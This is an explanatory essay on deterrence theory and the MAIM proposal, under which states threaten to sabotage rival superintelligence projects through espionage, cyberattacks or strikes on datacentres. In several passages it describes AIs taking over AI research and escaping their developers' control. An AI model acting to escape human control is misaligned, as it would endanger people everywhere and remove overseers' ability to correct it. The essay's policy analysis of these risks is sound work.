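# Deterrence and Sabotage in National-Security Strategy for Superintelligence

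## What makes a deterrent threat work?

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent, usually another state, from an action by making that action look too harmful to the opponent or too likely to fail. States did this long before nuclear weapons existed, but the modern theory dates from the years after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union each came to have nuclear weapons that the other could not reliably stop. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that similar logic applies to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, a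 condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Because MAIM is modeled on the nuclear standoff, this section begins with how deterrence works there and in ordinary military cases.

### The parts of a threat

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, uses Taiwan to illustrate deterrence. The United States (the deterrer) wants to keep China (the deterred party) from invading the island. The red line is the act that triggers a response, here the start of a large-scale attack, though the United States leaves it implicit under a policy of "strategic ambiguity". The threat is American military intervention plus severe economic penalties. It can influence China's leaders only if they believe that the United States is able to carry it out (capability) and would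 do so despite the harm to itself (will). The threatened harm must also be large enough to offset what China would gain by taking Taiwan (what MIRI calls potency).

A deterrer can impose that cost by denial or by punishment. Arming Taiwan so heavily that an invasion would probably fail is deterrence by denial. Threatening to cut China off from world trade, so that even a successful invasion would leave it worse off, is deterrence by punishment. In *Understanding Deterrence*, which also appears in Osinga and Sweijs's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021), RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An attacker can see the troops in its path, but punishment depends on a choice the defender has yet to make, and the attacker may bet that the defender will not follow through.

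Denial need not be complete to deter. Mazarr notes that American forces in Europe during the Cold War could not have held against the full Soviet army, but they ruled out a quick and easy seizure of territory and made escalation likely. MIRI points out, however, that denial may be too weak if it cannot come close to guaranteeing failure. The more an aggressor wants its objective, the more this matters.

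A government's will to carry out a threat is harder to demonstrate than its capability. In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. A government facing such doubts can make its threat more believable by giving up some of its own options. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an attacker who was counting on a retreat has to reconsider.

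Schelling also insisted that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. If he expects to be shot anyway, he gains nothing by stopping and has a reason to shoot first. Mazarr finds the same thing in the historical cases, where deterrence succeeded more often when states combined threats with concessions than when they used threats alone.

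Deterrence in the strict sense is meant to keep an opponent from starting something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw or dismantle, and he thought it was harder. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, but a compeller has to set a deadline, usually has to begin inflicting the harm before the threat is believed, and has to say how much compliance is enough. "Go back" is a less clear demand than "stop where you are" because it doesn't specify how far.

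Even a well-backed red line can fail if an adversary crosses it in steps too small to be worth a fight. Schelling gave the example of a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call these salami tactics, and they work wherever there is no clear break between small violations and large ones.

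All of this has to happen in the mind of the state being deterred. Mazarr calls perceptions the dominant variable, and his cases are sobering for anyone who thinks superior force is enough. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders saw national ruin in the alternatives and talked themselves into believing they could win. North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990 faced American threats so vague that both could imagine getting away with it. He boils hundreds of studies down to three conditions: how badly the aggressor wants to act, how clear the defender is about what it forbids and what it will do, and whether the aggressor believes in the defender's capability and will. MIRI draws partly on Mazarr for a longer checklist:

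1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability is believable.
5. So is its will.
6. The threatened cost exceeds whatever the deterred state might gain on balance.
7. The deterred state weighs costs and benefits at all. It need not do so perfectly.

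### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first. Strategists call this ability to retaliate "second-strike capability". Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, built his strategy on it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes his ultimate deterrent as an unmistakable ability to destroy an attacker "as a viable society", and records his view that American forces were more than adequate even after a surprise Soviet first strike.

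Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, break the mechanism into seven features:

1. The red line is clear. A rival may own nuclear weapons, but the moment it launches them the victim should retaliate.
2. The victim can see the missiles coming in time to react.
3. The victim knows who sent them, so the reply goes to the right place.
4. The victim's ability to retaliate very probably survives the first strike.
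5. The retaliation very probably succeeds, because the attacker cannot intercept it.
6. Losing control of the weapons is very hard. A warhead is inert and does not launch itself.
7. Both sides understand all of the above.

A leader who knows these things must expect to lose his own cities if he strikes, whatever the strike achieves, and he knows that his rival has reached the same conclusion, so neither launches. Wildeford and Delaney note an exception to the first feature in a footnote. For countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, the line is building the bomb itself. Wildeford and Delaney regard that line as fairly visible too.

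MIRI's list of requirements for deterrence in general largely overlaps with Wildeford and Delaney's list for nuclear deterrence. Both require a clear line and some way to see a rival cross it. MIRI's "capability" covers both the survival of the retaliatory force and its ability to get through. Nuclear threats are almost automatically potent, since few conquests are worth the loss of one's own cities. Mutual understanding, the last of the nuclear features, corresponds to a well-communicated red line and a credible threat. Only Wildeford and Delaney list attribution and loss of control, while only MIRI lists will and responsiveness to costs as separate items. Wildeford and Delaney seem to assume that a country under nuclear attack would fire back.

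A threat of nuclear retaliation can be hard to believe, because once the missiles have landed, retaliation saves nobody, and a coolly rational government might see no point in it. It is even harder to believe that a government would start a nuclear exchange over an ally or an island. Such threats can still work, partly because they do not have to be certain to be carried out. On 22 October 1962, early in the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought this threat was inconsistent with Kennedy's own policy of proportionate response, but not entirely incredible. He argued that even if Kennedy had promised restraint, one nuclear explosion in North America could have set off all-out war, because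 no government can guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, retells Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike his match on purpose, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely, and the other has to take that into account.

### Why striking first must not pay

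Even under MAD, a state can still be tempted to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The worry is that fear could compound, as each side fears an attack, then fears what the other side's fear may lead it to do, and so on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, and none if neither struck. The expected harm from waiting is then 100 times the probability of an attack, so once the country's leaders put that probability above 60 per cent, striking first looks better. The rival can make the same calculation and grows more nervous, which gives the first country more reason to fear an attack. If both sides had secure retaliatory forces, so that striking first brought 98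 units of harm instead of 60, the leaders would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of an attack before pre-empting it made sense. A rumour or an ambiguous radar signal would not make them that sure.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. On this view, weapons that can destroy cities but cannot hit the enemy's missiles are better for stability, because they give neither side a reason to strike first. Very accurate missiles are worse, because they can destroy the other side's forces on the ground. A weapon's effect on stability depends little on whether it adds to the total number of weapons. Schelling also thought that two governments could cooperate on arms while thoroughly distrusting each other, because both would lose from a false alarm or a panic.

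Missile defence fails the same test, even though it is purely protective. A defence that could not stop a full-scale attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike, so building one can look like preparing to strike first. Even a rival that does not read it that way can respond by building more missiles. McNamara made this second argument against Nike-X, a proposed American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. According to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, he expected the Soviet Union to add just enough offensive power to overwhelm it, so the United States would spend billions of dollars and be no safer. He made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". That September, McNamara publicly warned of a nuclear "action-reaction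 phenomenon" in the speech excerpted in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, though he used the same speech to announce a lighter defence.

The two governments agreed to limits five years later, signing the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force that October, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. Each side could defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not become a regional defence. According to the official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country thereby leaves the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

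The allowance for missile fields fits the same purpose, because defending missiles helps the retaliatory force survive without protecting the hostages in the cities. A 1976 amendment cut the allowance to one site per country, according to *ABM Treaty*, a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians for disarmament. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States dismantled its only site, in North Dakota, the same year. The treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew.

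For thirty years, the two countries remained vulnerable to destruction partly by agreement. They agreed to this because new technology could have made one side less vulnerable. A better interceptor, or a way of finding submarines, could have given that side an advantage in striking first. Some strategists now wonder whether AI could help find submarines.

### How stable was it?

Historians dispute how well mutual deterrence worked during the Cold War. In 1967, the biochemist and arms-control adviser Paul Doty called it an "unpleasant code by which to live" but one that had worked. According to the National Security Archive collection that quotes him, neither superpower would accept an inferior position, and both kept seeking an advantage. Governments fully confident in MAD would have had little reason to seek one. The absence of nuclear war fits the theory, but it also fits a more fragile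 arrangement that survived by luck, and one Cold War is too little evidence to settle which explanation is right.

The near-misses are the strongest evidence for luck. In 1962 the risk was escalation. There were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the US president had publicly committed to a response that he might not have been able to keep limited. In 1983 the risk came from a false alarm. On 26 September, Soviet satellites signalled that missiles were on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling had asked for forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed, and the Soviet forces did not. But Wildeford and Delaney count a clear view of an incoming attack among MAD's strengths, and for some minutes the Soviet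 warning system had shown an attack that did not exist.

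## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction propose?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival governments threaten to disable each other's superintelligence projects, so neither dares to make an outright bid for dominance. The reasoning is that a government has reason to stop a rival's project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control of the superintelligence. A rival that keeps control may be able to dominate every other country, while one that loses control puts every country in danger, including itself. The rival can reason the same way about the government's own projects.

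A superintelligence that stayed under control might give its owner a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that no rival could resist, even one with nuclear weapons. In his launch post for the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025) (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks concedes that this would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, which he calls "a high bar". He gave examples two weeks later in a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*. AI might help to locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to design a missile defence good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Promises not to misuse such power would reassure nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American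 pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.)

The danger of losing control comes mainly from what the authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs take over AI research completely and design their own successors. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers that builds an AI able to do their job. The company could run 100,000 copies at once, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. He added that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he described as the three most cited AI researchers, all think developers might lose control of such a process. Losing control would threaten a country's allies as much as its enemies.

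The argument does not depend on how likely a loss of control is, which experts disagree about widely. In an invented example, a government would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival lost control of a superintelligence and 80 if the rival kept control and dominated. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent expects 81 units of harm from a finished superintelligence, and someone who puts it at 90 per cent expects 98, so both want the project stopped. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* considered this a strength, because governments need only believe that superintelligence is possible.

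The argument depends on how likely the government thinks the project is to produce a superintelligence. If it puts the chance at only 10 per cent, the expected harm falls to between 8 and 10 units, and sabotage that risked 20 units of retaliation would make no sense. The argument also assumes that being dominated would be nearly as bad as a global catastrophe. A government that expected to live tolerably under a dominant rival would have less reason to risk sabotage.

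### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". They describe a range of options, which make up an escalation ladder from the quietest to the most violent:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI developers are building. This breaks nothing, but an attacker needs the information to choose a target later.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly interfere with a project, for instance by degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model) so that the finished AI disappoints. The owner may never learn that anyone interfered.
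3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker disrupts a datacentre, or the power supply it depends on, and accepts that the victim will notice.
4. **Kinetic strikes.** The attacker physically destroys or damages datacentres. The authors expect some leaders to contemplate this if cyberattacks fail, but they consider it "likely unnecessary".
5. **Broader hostilities.** In dire circumstances, a state might threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, or start up the ladders that already exist for conventional and nuclear conflict.

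Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies mostly on deterrence by denial. Sabotage threatens a would-be monopolist's project, whereas nuclear retaliation threatens its cities. Only broader hostilities would clearly add punishment beyond the project's failure. A threat to wreck a training run is more credible than a threat to start a nuclear war because carrying it out would harm the attacker much less. It would also harm the victim much less, so a determined government may go ahead with its project anyway.

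Hendrycks would prefer that states never go beyond cyberattacks. He told Frazier and colleagues that the United States should get better at spying on foreign AI projects and at using cyberattacks to disable datacentres and their power supplies. A country that could reliably stop a project this way would not need to bomb it. On this view, a larger arsenal of cyberweapons makes the standoff safer, although a rival that watched the arsenal grow might disagree.

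### Why the authors call it the default

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI projects are already easy to spy on and sabotage, so a state that tries for a monopoly on advanced AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Once leaders on all sides recognise this, they have a reason to hold back, so MAIM can begin without a treaty.

Much of the proposal depends on how companies build AI today. Hendrycks and Khoja point to datacentres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and they think the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a country a long time and leave it less to spend on the AI itself.

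Hendrycks and colleagues use a diagram to compare the possible outcomes of a race between the United States and China. A bid for dominance by either country is unstable, because it leads to attacks that disable AI infrastructure on both sides. A mutual halt is unstable too, since either country could quietly break it. They consider the default and most stable outcome to be one in which each country could maim the other's projects but neither does.

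Hendrycks does not see this as very new. He told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that the broader idea was shared vulnerability. He said China could take down an American power grid fairly easily, but holds off because the United States would probably retaliate in kind and because the two economies depend on each other. He expects AI to follow the same pattern.

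The threat covers only destabilising AI projects, meaning those that rivals believe could give their owner dominance or escape the owner's control. It would not apply to most AI work, including some that is dangerous in other ways. Hendrycks thought, for example, that an AI expert in virology would probably not provoke sabotage between superpowers. Such an AI would help terrorists far more than it would help a country that already has nuclear weapons, so the superpowers would share an interest in keeping it from spreading. An AI that could find submarines would be much more likely to provoke an attack.

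### Keeping the standoff stable

The authors expect that states will have to maintain the default. They compare this to the ABM Treaty, which kept each superpower vulnerable to the other, and suggest several ways states could take similar care over AI.

States should make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance. If both sides know that a cyberattack on a training run is a warning about that project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Each side's readiness to sabotage also has to be common knowledge, because a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

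Another measure is to put large datacentres far from cities. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this borrows from the nuclear idea of "city avoidance", in which each side aims its weapons at military bases and spares the other's population. Distance matters for cyberattacks as well as missiles, because if a datacentre shares a power plant with a city, disabling the plant cuts power to residents who have nothing to do with AI and puts their government under much more pressure to retaliate.

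The authors also want formal understandings that states will not fortify their datacentres. A datacentre that no rival could sabotage would let its owner make a bid for dominance without fearing the response, as a working missile defence would have done in the Cold War. Even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival into acting early. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks still wants AI companies to be secure against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but he calls security against a superpower "a remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less important. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he added that superpower-proof secrecy would take many years, damage American competitiveness and probably make things less stable.

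MAIM is unusual in requiring a government to deliberately leave its country's most valuable technology exposed to its main rival, and to trust that rival to interfere only when a project becomes dangerous. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability under the ABM Treaty, but only after each had built a nuclear force that could survive a first strike. MAIM has no equivalent to that force, unless one counts the nuclear weapons themselves.

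Inspections would help rivals distinguish dangerous AI projects from others. From outside, a datacentre serving customers may look much like one training a superintelligence, and a nervous government might sabotage both. States that can sabotage each other's projects have leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, as a case in which rivals gave up secrecy for stability.

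Human inspectors might carry away trade secrets or classified information, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving some of the work to AIs. An AI inspector could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complies with the agreed limits, a yes-or-no answer that Hendrycks calls a "single-bit" signal in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and they might find it hard to agree on who should build it. Hendrycks thinks the technology still needs work and wants researchers to pursue it aggressively.

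Joint off-switches would take cooperation further. If rival governments shared a means of shutting down a dangerous project, a government that feared the project could stop it without hacking or bombing anything. Both sides would have to accept this power to disable projects, which would require far more agreement than the default, where each side holds that power against the other's wishes.

### The strategies the authors reject

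Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach a multipolar strategy because it leaves several powers in place and none in control. They contrast it with three other strategies.

The "hands-off" strategy would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies would not have to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and they could sell advanced chips to any buyer and publish powerful models for anyone to download. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects this approach because it would give dangerous capabilities to terrorists as well as rival states.

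Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would stop work, either immediately or when tests showed that their models had become hazardous. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that militaries want hazardous capabilities such as hacking. Without verification, each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would therefore continue too. Hendrycks doesn't expect companies to stop voluntarily either. He told Frazier and colleagues that competition largely determines how companies behave, whatever their leaders think about safety.

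MAIM resembles a moratorium. If it worked as planned, nobody would race through an intelligence recursion, so the most dangerous kind of AI research would halt. The two differ in enforcement. A voluntary halt depends on each side's good faith, whereas under MAIM a state that goes ahead anyway can expect sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also connect the two, saying that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations.

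The monopoly strategy calls for one project to reach superintelligence first and use it to secure lasting superiority. Its best-known form is an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks argues in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that rivals would sabotage such a project. Its datacentres would be easy to find and hit. Many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and many others could not get a security clearance. He told Frazier and colleagues that nobody could keep the project secret, since satellites would spot an enormous datacentre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. He also doubted that the United States could count on a large lead over China.

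The case against monopoly and the case for MAIM both depend on sabotage being easy. If it is as easy as *Superintelligence Strategy* claims, a Manhattan Project would fail, and the threat of sabotage should deter anyone from starting one. If a country could protect its project well enough to finish it, both the deterrent and the main practical objection to monopoly would weaken.

Deterrence is one part of a larger strategy that also covers nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, because the authors do not think the threat of sabotage can reliably restrain them. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, protect the most powerful models from theft, and give companies reasons to build in safeguards against misuse. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither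 gains when terrorists get bioweapons expertise. To stay competitive without racing to superintelligence, a country would use AI in its armed forces, write laws to govern AI agents, cushion the disruption from automation, and make more of its own chips so that an invasion of Taiwan would not cut off its supply. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that great powers could keep competing hard over chips, robotics and drones without threatening one another's survival.

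### How the standoff should end

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually, and they leave open the possibility of building superintelligence later. They hope that countries which avoid a destabilising race will grow rich from ordinary AI. Prosperity could make their leaders more interested in trade and less willing to take risks, and tensions between the great powers might ease. They think humanity could then attempt an intelligence recursion slowly, with several countries supervising it and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

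The project would do the same kind of research that the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent, but its supervisors and their tolerance for risk would be different. With no rival about to overtake them, the supervisors could pause whenever something looked wrong. Every country able to sabotage the project would also share in its success, and so would have less reason to sabotage it. The countries would still have to agree on what the AI should value, and the paper proposes a citizens' assembly for this.

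Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that any such project would come much later. MAIM would have to hold until then, for years, while AI keeps improving and the temptation to defect may grow. Rivals would also have to move from threatening each other's datacentres to running a joint project, a much bigger step than any arms-control agreement described so far. The ABM Treaty, for example, limited what each side could build without requiring them to build anything together.

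### Is MAIM a description or a recommendation?

The argument makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that states are already in a position where a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage. The normative claim is that they should preserve that position and make it more stable. The FAQ in *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes describing MAIM from advocating it, which matters because either claim could be true without the other. States might be in a standoff they ought to escape, or they might benefit from a standoff that does not exist yet.

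Hendrycks and his co-authors have stated the descriptive claim with varying confidence. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. The executive summary reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* makes a weaker claim, that states are "already approaching" a dynamic like MAD. Hendrycks was more cautious still when he spoke to Frazier and colleagues. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later", not claiming that Chinese officials thought in these terms. He expected them and others to start thinking this way as AI advanced and more decision-makers saw how powerful it could become.

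The interview contains the most defensible version. States may already have the means to sabotage one another's AI projects, but deterrence depends on what the state being deterred believes (section 1). If China's leaders have never considered that a race to superintelligence might provoke sabotage, that possibility cannot be deterring them yet, even if their projects are vulnerable to it.

The authors are also inconsistent about whether states will threaten sabotage or carry it out. The launch post says that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, whereas the expert version of the paper says that they "may threaten to sabotage" them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* covers both possibilities with "threaten or employ". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney reads the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals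 with cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes. If deterrence succeeds, these attacks never happen, so repeated sabotage of datacentres would confirm that forecast but would be evidence against MAIM as a source of stability.

Some sympathetic readers found the mixture of prediction and advice uncomfortable. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the launch post, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. The person who promoted it there praised its candour but disliked that it presented desired outcomes as "inevitable to happen", and thought the paper seemed to be trying too hard to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is fair, but the prediction could still prove true. If enough officials believe that a race to superintelligence will provoke sabotage, they will plan for it, which will make the belief more accurate. Hendrycks was open about wanting the idea to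 be "lying around" for policymakers to pick up when AI became more prominent.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the paper's critics and recast its argument. Khoja thought the new essay perhaps made a better case for AI deterrence than the original. The biggest change was that MAIM was no longer the default. In the March version it was, and states needed only to recognise their situation for it to have a stabilising effect. In the September version, the default is "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack each other's projects without agreed rules, and MAIM is the set of measures that would turn this into something more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja say escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not adopt cooperative measures. This makes the descriptive claim much less comforting and the recommendations more important.

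Hendrycks and Khoja still say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but they now add that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to reach those more stable forms, since states will not readily let inspectors in without a strong reason.

They also distinguish MAIM more sharply from nuclear deterrence. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, but MAIM relies on preemption, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A state would disable a rival's project because it feared the project, without waiting for the rival to attack. They argue that the victim therefore does not need to know who was responsible, because a developer who expects sabotage from somewhere has a reason to hold back anyway. The original paper already used the phrase "preventive sabotage", so this is more a clarification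 than a change of position. But the difference means that the comparison with MAD supports MAIM less than the name suggests, since under MAIM a country can be attacked without having attacked anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja are firmer about what should trigger a response. They name intelligence recursion as the red line and say that sabotage would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were autonomously designing the next generation of AI. They consider "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) too vague a threshold because it has no agreed definition. But they think governments could leave some lines ambiguous at first and clarify them through talks. If the talks failed, a government could use mild sabotage to signal to its rival that it had gone too far.

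Hendrycks and Khoja also lowered the standard for success. Even if a rival kept pursuing superintelligence, they argue, the threat of sabotage could steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would at least know its intentions. This makes MAIM easier to defend but harder to test, because both restraint and defiance can now count in its favour. They do make one prediction that could prove wrong, which is that no state would in practice pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. They need this to hold only "for some years", until states can move to verifiable deterrence.

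## Would a lead in AI let one state dominate the others?

Part of the case for sabotage is the fear that a rival that kept control of a superintelligence would dominate everyone else. That fear is justified only if a lead in AI would bring dominance. A country that could come second, defend itself and catch up later would have much less reason to risk a war by attacking a datacentre. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the same point about the race as a whole. If AI does not give the winner decisive superiority, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the other countries could resist the winner, at least jointly, and might eventually catch up.

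### Two kinds of dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most contests while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic-pulse devices that burn out electronics, or a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly would also upset the nuclear balance, whether by revealing the locations of submarines and mobile launchers, by stopping missiles, or through inventions nobody can foresee.

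A strategic monopoly is close to what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Delaney distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win any confrontation but might suffer heavy losses, which an overwhelming advantage would let it avoid. A leader with only a decisive advantage might therefore leave its rivals alone because winning would not be worth the losses.

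Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line where they do because of nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* and later discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Winter-Levy argued that a dispute between nuclear powers tends to go to the side with more resolve, regardless of which side is richer or better armed. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage lets Washington impose demands that Moscow or Pyongyang sees as a threat to its survival. If AI multiplied American wealth again, the effect on such disputes might be smaller than one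 would expect.

This protection has limits. James Acton and Ankit Panda, two nuclear specialists at Carnegie, observe that nuclear threats are most credible when a state's existence is in danger. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (2026), they point out that Ukraine has kept trying to liberate the territories Russia annexed, and even seized some Russian land in Kursk, despite Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats. By the same logic, a state with subnuclear dominance could probably take a lot from a nuclear-armed rival, perhaps including markets and disputed islands, as long as it did not threaten the rival's survival.

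Using the most destructive subnuclear weapons might provoke nuclear retaliation, however. American nuclear forces are meant to deter "strategic attacks", a category that seems to include non-nuclear attacks on the vital interests of the United States or its allies. A cyberattack that wrecked a country's power and water systems in a day would probably qualify.

Fear of a rival's dominance below the nuclear level might be reason enough for espionage and covert sabotage. Bombing a nuclear power's datacentres is far riskier, and the case for it rests mostly on the fear of a strategic monopoly.

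### How a short lead could become a long one

Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a monopoly to come from an intelligence recursion. Their example, a smaller version of the one Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues, is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at 100 times human pace. Although this is nominally the labour of a million people, they consider an overall speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The modest figure is sensible because the researchers need chips to run experiments, and making more copies of them does not increase the supply of chips.

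The same arithmetic applies to a lead. Suppose one country trails another by four months when the leader's recursion begins and the leader's progress becomes ten times faster. When the follower reaches the point where the leader started, four months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. If the follower can then begin an equally fast recursion, it stays four months behind on the calendar, but that gap now represents 40 months of progress at the old pace. If it cannot, the gap keeps growing. A year into the leader's recursion, the leader has made ten years of progress and the follower one, so with the original four months the gap is more than nine years.

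The result depends heavily on the illustrative factor of ten. If automation only doubled the pace, the four-month lag would equal eight months of progress at the original pace, which a rival could probably tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a recursion without an explosion could let a state outpace its rivals, and that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

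Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that any country would pull so far ahead:

1. AI may keep improving without a sudden jump. They thought this described 2022 to 2025 fairly well, with China only about six months behind the United States when they wrote.
2. A follower could steal the leading model, since a trained AI is a set of files that a thief can copy.
3. A country that fell behind in AI could still harden its nuclear forces enough to be able to retaliate.

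In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending *Superintelligence Strategy* replied that none of this contradicts the paper. The reader argued that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, however advanced either is. If both governments were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less incentive to sabotage each other. But if development accelerates, a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability. At a tenfold speed-up, the six-month lag that Wildeford and Delaney found reassuring would equal 60 months of progress at the earlier pace.

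That answers the first doubt well if a recursion happens and delivers the speed-up. Theft is harder to answer, because a follower that copied the leader's model mid-recursion would close most of the gap at once, though perhaps not for long. Delaney notes that China has less computing power and might be unable to compete even with the same models. In the recursion example, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run 1,000 copies of the stolen AI researcher, compared with the leader's 10,000.

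Even a lead of several years might not be decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb for about four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, slightly longer than the 40 months in the example, but it did not use that monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they did not want to be seen as the aggressor. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, regard superintelligence as more than a single weapon because it would speed up all later military research, so a follower that copied one breakthrough would already be facing the next. They compare the possible mismatch to that between the conquistadors and the Aztecs.

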